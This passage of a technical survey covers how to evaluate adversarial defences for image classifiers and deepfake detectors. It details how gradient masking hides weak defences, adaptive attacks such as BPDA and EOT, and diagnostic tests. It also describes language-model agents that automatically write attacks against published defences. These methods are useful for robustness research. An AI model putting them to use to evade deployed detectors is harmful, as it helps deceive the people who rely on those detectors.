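Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to every defence at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The ImageNet dataset in the table is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Perturbation budgets are fractions of the brightness range, so 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Attack | Remaining accuracy |
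|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
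| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (root mean square) | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Ordinary gradient | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | Ordinary gradient | 15% |

The first seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks did not disprove the claims made for the two forms of adversarial training.

These accuracies can't be used to rank the defences, because the defences were tested on different images and with different perturbation budgets. Cascade adversarial training had useful gradients but was not very robust. It trains a network partly on adversarial examples calculated for an earlier network, and it kept 15% accuracy at half the usual budget, while ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% at the same budget.

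The table shows each defence alone, but thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend were also proposed for use with adversarial training. Neither thermometer encoding nor PixelDefend made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. One of the input transformations, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it chooses the patches.

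Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's internal features are spaced relative to those of its neighbours. Its designers offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded a detector based on this measure without trying to recover its gradient. They ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as benign, close to the 98% of unaltered images it passed.

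The selection also limits what the study shows about defences in general, because the study left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one presented as robust only to black-box attacks.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Designers responded by testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that hardly any designers did this in 2017 but nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences, including one for speech recognition, from three leading conferences, and found a stronger attack on each than its designers had used. The table gives six results for image classifiers.

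| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged over 20,000 nearby points |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Ran the search for longer and added a different attack |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaged over 40 random deletions |
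| Mixup inference | 57% | 44% | Calculated the gradient through the whole defence |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% | Aimed at one wrong class at a time |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version with detectors alone | 55% | 37% | Aimed at one wrong class at a time |

K-winners-take-all deliberately masks gradients. In each layer of the network it keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which values are kept and make the output jump. Between jumps the output hardly changes, and the exact gradient describes only the short flat stretch around the image. The attack instead estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. The defence also made adversarial training less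 effective, since the same network would have kept considerable accuracy under attack without k-winners-take-all.

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. It did not mask gradients, but its designers had tested it with only ten PGD steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original, fooled the classifier on the remaining images.

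An attack with a good gradient can also fail if it has the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences flags an image as adversarial if random noise shifts its logits in an unusual way. Its original evaluation used PGD with EOT, which produced images that resisted the noise but were detectable by their abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised their images to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71% to 17%, and to zero once they also averaged over the noise.

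The new attacks used existing techniques. Designers had mostly tested their defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, without working out what attack each new defence required. When the new attacks targeted the classifier inside ME-Net directly, it still kept at least 10% accuracy, so training on reconstructed images had apparently made it slightly robust.

### The dispute over diffusion purification

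Later defences revived the idea behind PixelDefend using diffusion models, which are better image generators. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds some noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's change, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification.

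This process has a gradient, but it is hard to calculate. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can use up the available memory when there are dozens of steps. Tests of several earlier purifiers therefore used only BPDA, which leaves the purifier out of the backward pass. The DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every result. This method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the software that solves the equation.

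In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated gradients through a shortened purifier. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74% under an attack with adjoint gradients and 47% under the same kind of attack with gradients from the shortened purifier. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, was 76% under BPDA and 24% with gradients from the shortened purifier.

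BPDA was the weakest of the three methods against DiffPure, leaving it with 81% accuracy. A likely explanation is that the identity function approximates an effective purifier poorly, because it leaves the attacker's change intact while the purifier removes much of it. Only a gradient calculated through the purifier shows which changes survive.

The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, left DiffPure at 64% accuracy even with the better gradients. Plain PGD, with 200 steps and 20 samples per step, lowered it to 47%.

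Since the shortened purifier gives only an approximate gradient, an exact one might have reduced accuracy further. *ADBM* (2024) tested this with checkpointing, which saves memory by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. With exact gradients and heavy averaging, DiffPure kept 46% accuracy, almost the same as in Lee and Kim's test. It kept 41% with a sampler that adds no fresh randomness during denoising, so a little of the remaining accuracy may depend on randomness.

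DiffPure lost more than a third of its claimed robust accuracy, but it did not collapse as PixelDefend had. The 46% is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and it applies to small photographs and a general classifier.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The 2024 defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines several of these obstacles. It feeds the network copies of the image at different resolutions with random noise added, and computes class scores from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so that badly wrong scores from one layer cannot decide the result.

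*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* added one technique at a time, using a budget of 8/255 and 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, calculated with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
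| The same, with more steps and samples and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest drop in accuracy came from replacing CrossMax with a stand-in. The attackers used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, then tested the finished images on the real defence. BPDA, by contrast, uses a stand-in only for the backward pass. Using a stand-in for both passes had failed against PixelDefend, so an attacker may have to try both this method and BPDA. Averaging gradients helped up to about 100 samples per step, with no consistent gain beyond that.

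An earlier version of the evaluation reported results from image changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. The attack ran in stages and measured each stage's change from the end of the previous stage rather than from the original image. One of the defence's designers found the mistake. The evaluators now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. The table gives the corrected results.

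### The cost of averaging

Averaging multiplies the computation an attack needs, and some designers of defences, such as random resizing and padding, have treated this as protection. Researchers have nevertheless run attacks that, at the settings above, take 4,000 gradient calculations per image against DiffPure (200 steps of 20 samples), 8,000 against ME-Net and up to 40,000 against Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The attack they ran against k-winners-take-all uses two million perturbed copies.

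A defender could add more noise. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of samples needed, so in the invented example the attacker would need about 1,082 samples instead of 271 to get the sign right 95% of the time. But noise also disturbs the defender's answers. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could get a wrong answer by submitting the same image repeatedly. The defender can fix this by averaging over more runs, but has to do those runs for every image, while the attacker needs extra samples only for the images they want to get through.

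Slow defences are harder to test thoroughly. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to process each image, so Tramèr and colleagues ran only the best attack they had already developed, which reduced its accuracy to 13%. They did not test that version with adversarial training, because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. They also stopped testing Mixup inference early because of the computation required. Slow defences may keep higher published accuracies partly because researchers have attacked them less thoroughly.

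### Attackers who do not know the defence

Another objection is that a real attacker may not know which defence is in place. Mixup inference, which blends each incoming image with randomly chosen others and averages the results, owed nearly all of its benefit to the attacker not knowing about it. Under attack, the classifier had 42.5% accuracy without the defence. With the defence, it had 63.4% against an attacker who was unaware of the blending, but 43.9% against one who calculated the gradient through it.

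Tramèr and colleagues argue that defending against a naive attacker is not hard, and recommend that designers report tests against one only as a check, in an appendix. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep the weights secret, but argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model. An attack can also break a secret defence by luck, as one that ignored the local intrinsic dimensionality defence did.

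### Automating the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against automating them with a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but a weaker one against using a language-model agent, which can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the published defences, broke 11 of them and 13 of the simplified ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified ones but fewer of the published ones (the paper gives 6 in one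 place and 9 in another).

The researchers divided the work into stages. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and calculated some kind of gradient for 22. The gradient was good enough for a single-step attack on 13 and for a full PGD attack on 11. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old or untidy research code, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. But the agents also had trouble with the techniques themselves. One agent attempted something like BPDA with a stand-in gradient that just added up the pixel values, which is unrelated to what the defence computes. When following a gradient did not lead to adversarial examples, the best agent never found the right remedy.

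Attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The benchmark used simplified versions of some defences, so a success on it does not prove that the original defence is broken. The failures are even weaker evidence of what is possible now, because the models date from early 2025 or before and later ones are much better at programming.

More recent work on language models suggests that agents can also improve on existing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from more than 30 published attack methods and developed more effective ones. The paper argues that designers should have to test any new defence against this kind of automated search.

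## How to tell a masked gradient from real robustness

When an attack on a defended detector fails, either no adversarial examples exist or the attack missed them, and the evaluator has to work out which. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence is masking its gradients. None of them should appear when an attack works properly.

### Five warning signs

One sign of a masked gradient is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack such as PGD can take the same first step as the single-step fast gradient sign method and then improve on it, so it should succeed at least as often. If it succeeds less often, it has probably got stuck in a local minimum.

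Another sign of a masked gradient is that a score-based or transfer attack beats a white-box attack. An attacker with the weights can also run Square Attack or train a substitute model, so access to the weights can't make an attacker weaker. This sign appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, where adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

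An attack that can change an image by any amount should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace a fake with a photograph that the detector labels real. If the attack fails on any image, it is flawed.

Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that an attack with a useful gradient misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest testing this with 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. In the first section's invented linear detector, following the gradient lowered the logit by 4.7, while the best of 100,000 random changes would typically lower it by about 0.05.

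Finally, a larger budget should raise the success rate. Every change that a budget of 4/255 allows is also within a budget of 8/255, so the rate can't fall, and it must eventually reach 100%. On one of the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues trained, the success rate of a version of PGD did not rise steadily with the budget.

### What a sign proves

If a weak attack succeeds on an image where a strong one failed, the robust accuracy measured with the strong attack is too high. Gradient masking could be the cause, but so could a programming error or too few attack steps.

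A model can also show a warning sign and still be robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy under attack was proven to be at least 93.3%. The best gradient attack left 94.9% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 94.0%. The gradient attacks had therefore missed some adversarial examples, but the best of them overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by at most 1.6 percentage points.

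The signs can also be absent when gradients are masked, because they depend on how attacks compare. Suppose a white-box attack would reduce accuracy to 45% with a good gradient, but only reduces it to 60% because the gradient is noisy. If a transfer attack reduces accuracy to 75%, the white-box attack is still the stronger of the two, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the 60% figure is 15 points too high.

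### Noise that passes the checklist

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a real case of this kind. They cite eight papers that used the five signs as a checklist, taking their absence as evidence that a defence did not rely on masking. They tested one of these defences, parametric noise injection.

The defence adds fresh random noise to the network's weights, or to the outputs of its layers, every time the network processes an image. Each affected value $v$ becomes

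$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is normally distributed noise, scaled to the spread of the values in that part of the network, and $\alpha$ is a strength that the network learns during adversarial training.

Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They ran PGD for ten steps from five random starts. They also used EOT against the noisy networks, averaging 25 gradients per step. The table gives their results for noise in the weights with one learned strength per layer, at a budget of 4/255.

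| Attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 61.7% | 71.2% |
| PGD | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| PGD with EOT | No randomness to average | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add almost ten points of robust accuracy. Under PGD with EOT, the noisy network had six points less robust accuracy than the network without noise. The single-step attack did not beat PGD, so that warning sign of a masked gradient was absent.

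All sixteen noisy models that Popovic and colleagues tested looked better than their baselines under PGD and worse under PGD with EOT. Six of them were image transformers, a different type of network, and these scored only one or two points below their baselines under PGD with EOT.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist and did not report all five checks on their own models, which leaves a gap in the evidence. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but accept that the expanded checklist would still miss some masking.

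### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator does not have to choose the settings. Croce and Hein built it from two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

One version of PGD uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which for a correctly classified image is

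$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3},$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest logits in order. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so it does not saturate as the softmax does.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective attack on k-winners-take-all, the defence that makes the network's output discontinuous. It left only 20% accuracy, while the better version of PGD left 32% and FAB did not fool the classifier on a single image.

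Together the four attacks left the defence with 18.5% accuracy, which still greatly overstated its robustness, since the adaptive attack in the previous section reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

AutoAttack also needs modification before it can test a deepfake detector. Its difference of logits ratio requires three logits, and a detector has at most two. Replacing the third logit in the denominator with the second would make the ratio −1 for every correctly labelled image, so its gradient would be zero and the evaluator's own change would disable the attack. Mahmood and colleagues adapted the ratio for two classes, which makes it close to the margin loss.

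### Planting an adversarial example

The binarisation test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which flagged eleven of thirteen published evaluations, checks the attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. For each image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Make randomly altered copies of the image, some with changes well inside the budget and others with changes exactly at its limit.
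3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, with the original image in the first group. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for the original.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new classifier, and see whether it finds an adversarial example.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The earlier layers keep any masking they had, so an attack that failed because of masking should fail again. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because otherwise the new layer might remove the saturation that stopped the original attack.

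One evaluation reported 60% robust accuracy, but its attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%, and the corrected attack cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

The test can also be too easy. To check for this, the evaluator runs a random search with about as many tries as the attack had. For one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little. The other passed because the test could not detect its fault. Its attack tried to move each image away from the label the classifier had predicted, instead of the correct label, and so sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images,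 so this could not happen in the test.

An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defence might still be robust. If an attack passes, it can find planted adversarial examples, but these may be easier to find than those that occur without planting. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still scored below 95% on the test, so even they may have overestimated the defences' accuracy under attack.

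The test suits a detector like CNNSpot, which ends in a linear layer. A detector that measures how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the image has no such layer and would need its own version of the test.

### Watching the attack run

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators that software can calculate to find faults in an attack's progress, each with a suggested remedy.

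| Problem | What triggers the indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or the software returns an error | BPDA or a more stable calculation |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average across 100 tiny random changes to the image | EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
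| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Poor stand-in | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

Discarded success is a simple programming fault, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

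None of the indicators triggered for an undefended network, which PGD reduced to 0% accuracy, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. Defensive distillation triggered two indicators, one for an unavailable gradient and one for an attack that fails even with unlimited perturbation size. Attacking the logits then reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%.

Pintor and colleagues also examined six other published robust classifiers. An attack with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of the ten images they tried on each classifier, so they called the evaluations unreliable. They did not run a stronger attack on these models, so they did not show that the reported accuracies were too high. They also do not claim that a model is robust when no indicator triggers, since the indicators cover only known kinds of failure.

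A deepfake detector needs these checks on fakes and real images separately. In one of the ballot classifiers, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the 500 empty ones. The classifier gave the empty bubbles a probability of about $10^{-21}$ of being filled, which was still large enough to produce a nonzero gradient. If a detector had the same fault only on fakes, tests on real images would not reveal it.

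### Newer diagnostics

*RDI* (2025) proposes a measure that requires no attack. It compares the distances between classes in the network's internal features with the distances within each class, and takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD evaluation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines this measure with a check on whether an attack has stopped at a point where following the gradient makes no further progress, and runs both before the computationally intensive attacks.

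In this preprint, Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the screening had masked gradients. Few alarms were therefore false, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed. The RDI measure also ranked models in much the same order as AutoAttack, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because AutoAttack itself misses some vulnerabilities. Talluri cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by correcting for a loss in which one term's gradient is much larger than the other's. Talluri concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking in every kind of model.

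The slope comparison that *DRIFT* used as evidence against masking covers only a tiny part of a typical attack budget. The largest changes it measured had a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12, which is more than a thousand times as large.

### Diagnosing an invented detector

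Suppose a developer tests a defended deepfake detector on 100 fakes that it labels correctly before any attack. Every attack uses the same images, threshold and budget of 8/255, and the developer runs each finished file through the complete detector.

| Attack | Fakes still labelled fake |
|---|---|
| PGD | 70% |
| Transfer attack | 30% |
| Square Attack | 25% |

Two attacks with less access to the detector succeeded more often than the white-box attack, which is one of the five warning signs. PGD failed on 70 of the 100 fakes and Square Attack succeeded on 75, so Square Attack must have succeeded on at least 45 of the fakes where PGD failed. Each of those 45 has an adversarial example within the budget that PGD missed, so the developer can't claim 70% robust accuracy.

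The true accuracy is at most 25%, and these results may show that it is lower. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image, so that an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. The combined accuracy is 25% if the other two attacks also failed on all 25 fakes that the detector caught under Square Attack, and 0% if PGD or the transfer attack succeeded on each of them. The developer can check this from the saved files without running another attack.

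The table does not prove that the gradient is masked, because PGD may have had a bug or run for too few steps. The developer should look for zero gradients, run PGD for longer and attack the logit directly. If attacking the logit lowers accuracy to, say, 5%, while extra steps with the ordinary loss make no difference, saturation is the likely cause. If extra steps alone lower accuracy that far, PGD had stopped too early.

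The table also doesn't show that the remaining 25% is real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with low black-box accuracy as a strong sign of masking. If black-box accuracy is fair, it interprets the result as masking mixed with some real robustness. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong. One model that Croce and Hein tested had 89% accuracy under PGD with the ordinary loss and 36% under Square Attack, which looks like a mixture, but 0% under PGD with the difference of logits ratio.

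To judge whether the defence helped, the developer also needs results for the same detector without it. If Square Attack also leaves the undefended detector at 25%, the defence has made no measurable difference against that attack. If it leaves the undefended detector at 2%, the defence has made Square Attack less effective, although a better attack might remove that advantage.

If the results were reversed, with 25% under PGD and 70% under Square Attack, the warning sign would be absent. The developer would still need to try attacks suited to the defence, such as EOT if the detector uses randomness, because parametric noise injection also produced results in the expected order.

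## Adding random noise to the scores

Output perturbation defends against score-based attackers by altering the scores a network returns, either with random noise or with a fixed rule that misleads the attacker. Unlike parametric noise injection, it does not disturb the values inside the network.

These attackers rely on the output corresponding exactly to the image submitted, an assumption that Byun, Go and Kim (2021) spelled out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*. If the output is partly random, an attacker who sees a score fall can't tell whether the change to the image or the noise caused it. This is gradient masking, but only for an attacker with this kind of access, because the model's own gradient is unchanged.

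An attacker who holds the weights can simply run the network without the noise. Even if they leave the noise in, backpropagation returns the correct gradient, because the noise $v$ does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla_x\big(F(x)+v\big) = \nabla_x F(x).$$

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, suggest that researchers had neglected output noise because most defences came from work on white-box attacks, against which it is useless.

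### How noise swamps a slope estimate

Aithal and Li add normally distributed noise to the score of every class, with fresh noise for each query:

$$\tilde F_i(x) = F_i(x) + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

They call these scores logits, but they are probabilities between 0 and 1. The analysis concerns NES (natural evolution strategies), an attack that estimates slopes along random patterns $u$. The attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$ and tries to minimise $-\ln F_t(x)$. One pair of queries gives the slope estimate

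$$a = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{F_t(x-\beta u)}{F_t(x+\beta u)},$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. With noise, the attacker gets $A = a + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$ instead, where $Z$ is approximately normal with a mean of 1 and a variance of

$$\sigma_Z^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{F_t(x-\beta u)^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{F_t(x+\beta u)^2}.$$

The formula magnifies the noise by dividing it first by the probability of the target class, which averaged 0.001 or less in the models that Aithal and Li measured, and then by the step size, which is also small.

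The signal-to-noise ratio compares the square of the true slope with the average square of the error. If the two probabilities are nearly equal and differ by $\Delta F$, the ratio is about $(\Delta F)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Let $L$ be the most that the probability can change per unit of distance. The two images are $2\beta$ apart, so $\Delta F$ is at most $2L\beta$, which gives

$$\text{SNR} \le \frac{2L^2\beta^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

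When this ratio is far below 1, the sign of $A$ is close to random and the attack steps in the wrong direction almost half the time.

Aithal and Li convert the ratio into a number of queries by comparing gradient descent with a constant step to gradient descent with a randomly varying step. The number of queries is roughly proportional to 1/SNR, so ten times as much noise means about a hundred times as many queries. The derivation assumes that the attacker follows one fixed route to the adversarial example, along which the output moves steadily in one direction. Real attacks are less orderly, so the results are rough estimates. The table gives the estimates for noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

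| Images | Step size $\beta$ | Average $\Delta F$ | Predicted growth in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $9\times10^{6}$ times |
| CIFAR-10 | $10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{3}$ times |
| ImageNet | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ | $9\times10^{10}$ times |

Putting the average differences into the paper's formula reproduces all three ratios. The ratio for ImageNet is so large largely because its step size is a hundred times smaller than the others.

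Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.02 hardly changed the accuracy of the three models, because the winning class usually leads by much more than that. In the tests of score-based attacks, whenever the noise changed the winning class, Aithal and Li raised the original winner's score until it was the highest again.

At a noise level of 0.01, the success rate of NES on ImageNet fell from 100% to 2%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of AutoZOOM, another attack that estimates slopes, fell from 100% to 20%. An attack that takes its search directions partly from a substitute model still succeeded on 36% of ImageNet pictures.

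### Comparing two scores

A simpler calculation shows what the protection depends on. Suppose an attacker submits two images whose true scores differ by $d$. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If the attacker submits each image $N$ times and compares the averages, the higher average belongs to the right image with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{N}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

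To be right 95% of the time, the attacker needs $N = 2\,(1.645\,\sigma/d)^2$. The table gives the results for noise of 0.01, and its first row uses the average difference found on CIFAR-10.

| True difference in score | One comparison is right | Repeats per image to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 50.6% | About 13,500 |
| 0.002 | 55.6% | About 135 |
| 0.02 | 92.1% | 2 |

The number of repeats falls with the square of the difference, so the attacker's step size matters as much as the defender's noise. Aithal and Li argue that the attacker usually cannot control the difference, but their own bound rises with the square of the step size. They also argue, correctly, that a larger step makes the slope estimate less accurate, but this mainly affects attacks that estimate slopes. Square Attack does not estimate slopes and makes large changes from the start.

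Against an undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average. Sending each query twice would raise that to about 150, sending it 135 times to about 10,000, and sending it 13,500 times to nearly a million. These totals are probably too high, because an attack can recover from some mistakes and doesn't need 95% certainty at every step.

### Are repeated queries impractical?

Aithal and Li call repeated queries perhaps the best countermeasure, but conclude that once the noise reaches 0.0001, no realistic number of repeats would give the attacker the right direction even 70% of the time. By the two-score formula, however, a single comparison is right 92% of the time with noise of 0.0001 and a difference of 0.0002.

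Part of the gap comes from the size of the difference between the two scores. The example sets the slope $a$ to 1. With a step size and a class probability of 0.001 each, as on CIFAR-10, the scores differ by only 0.000001, which is 200 times less than the measured average. The median difference on CIFAR-10 was even smaller, at $3\times10^{-8}$, so a minority of large differences must account for most of the average. But even with a difference of 0.000001, about 5,500 repeats are enough to reach 70%, which is demanding but not impossible.

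The rest comes from how their attacker uses the logarithm. The attacker takes the logarithm of each noisy ratio, averages the results, and subtracts a correction of $\sigma_Z^2/\beta$. In the same example the correction is 20 and the true slope is 1, so the estimate comes out negative, and more repeats only reduce the spread around this wrong value. The correction comes from the approximations in the derivation. Noise shifts the logarithms of both scores by almost the same amount, so the shift cancels without any correction.

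An attacker can also average the raw scores before comparing them. The paper's appendix argues that this would take a similar number of repeats, but the argument requires $\sigma^2$ to be much smaller than $\beta F_t^2$, and in this example $\sigma^2$ is ten times larger.

Small class probabilities give the defender an advantage. If the true probability is 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 46% of the noisy scores are negative. Aithal and Li replaced these with their absolute values, which distorts the average. The averages of two scores near 0.001 then differ by only about 8% as much as the true scores do, and the attacker needs nearly 60 times as many repeated queries to tell them apart. The table above therefore applies only to scores far enough from 0 and 1 that the noise rarely pushes them outside that range.

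Aithal and Li also tested repeated queries. On CIFAR-10, repeating each query 1,000 times raised AutoZOOM's success rate from 20% to 30% with noise of 0.01, and from 42% to 54% with noise of 0.0001. They take these modest gains as evidence that the defence withstands averaging. But averaging 1,000 repeats should reduce noise of 0.01 to about 0.0003, and without repeats AutoZOOM succeeded 31% of the time with noise of 0.001 and 42% with noise of 0.0001. Averaging therefore removed nearly as much noise as expected, but the attack's small steps still left the score differences hard to detect.

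Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, later added noise only to the scores of images that the model classifies with low confidence. They reasoned that an attack has to pass through such images to reach another label, while ordinary users rarely submit them. On ImageNet, they added noise of 0.1 whenever the highest class probability was below 0.3. This lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas adding the same noise to every result lowered it by up to five.

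Every attack aimed at a particular class then succeeded on at most 8% of images, but Square Attack, which could aim at any wrong class, succeeded on 38%. Larger steps made little difference, but the tests did not combine them with repeated queries. A detector with two labels would need a different threshold, because the higher of two probabilities is never below 0.5.

### Noise on the image

Defenders can also add the noise to the image before the network processes it. Byun and colleagues reported that a small amount neutralised most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that small noise protects less than Byun's group had reported. In their analysis, the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. When both were 0.01, the NES attack succeeded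 on almost all CIFAR-10 images.

However, too large a step makes the attack fail more often. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%, because the slope measured over a long distance is a poor estimate of the slope at the image.

The average of many repeats approaches the true score against output noise, unless the service cuts off or folds back the noisy scores. Against input noise, it approaches the average score of many noisy versions of the image, which may differ from the true score. Qin and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error of a slope-estimating attack, and part of this limit remains however many repeats the attacker makes. An upper limit on the error does not prove that the attack must fail.

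In their tests, Square Attack failed on 30% of CIFAR-10 images with single queries and on 12% when it averaged ten repeats, within the same total of 10,000 queries. NES improved less, with its failure rate falling from 48% to 36% with five repeats and 34% with ten, even though its query allowance grew with the number of repeats. On ImageNet with a fixed allowance, averaging made NES slightly worse because it left fewer queries for taking steps.

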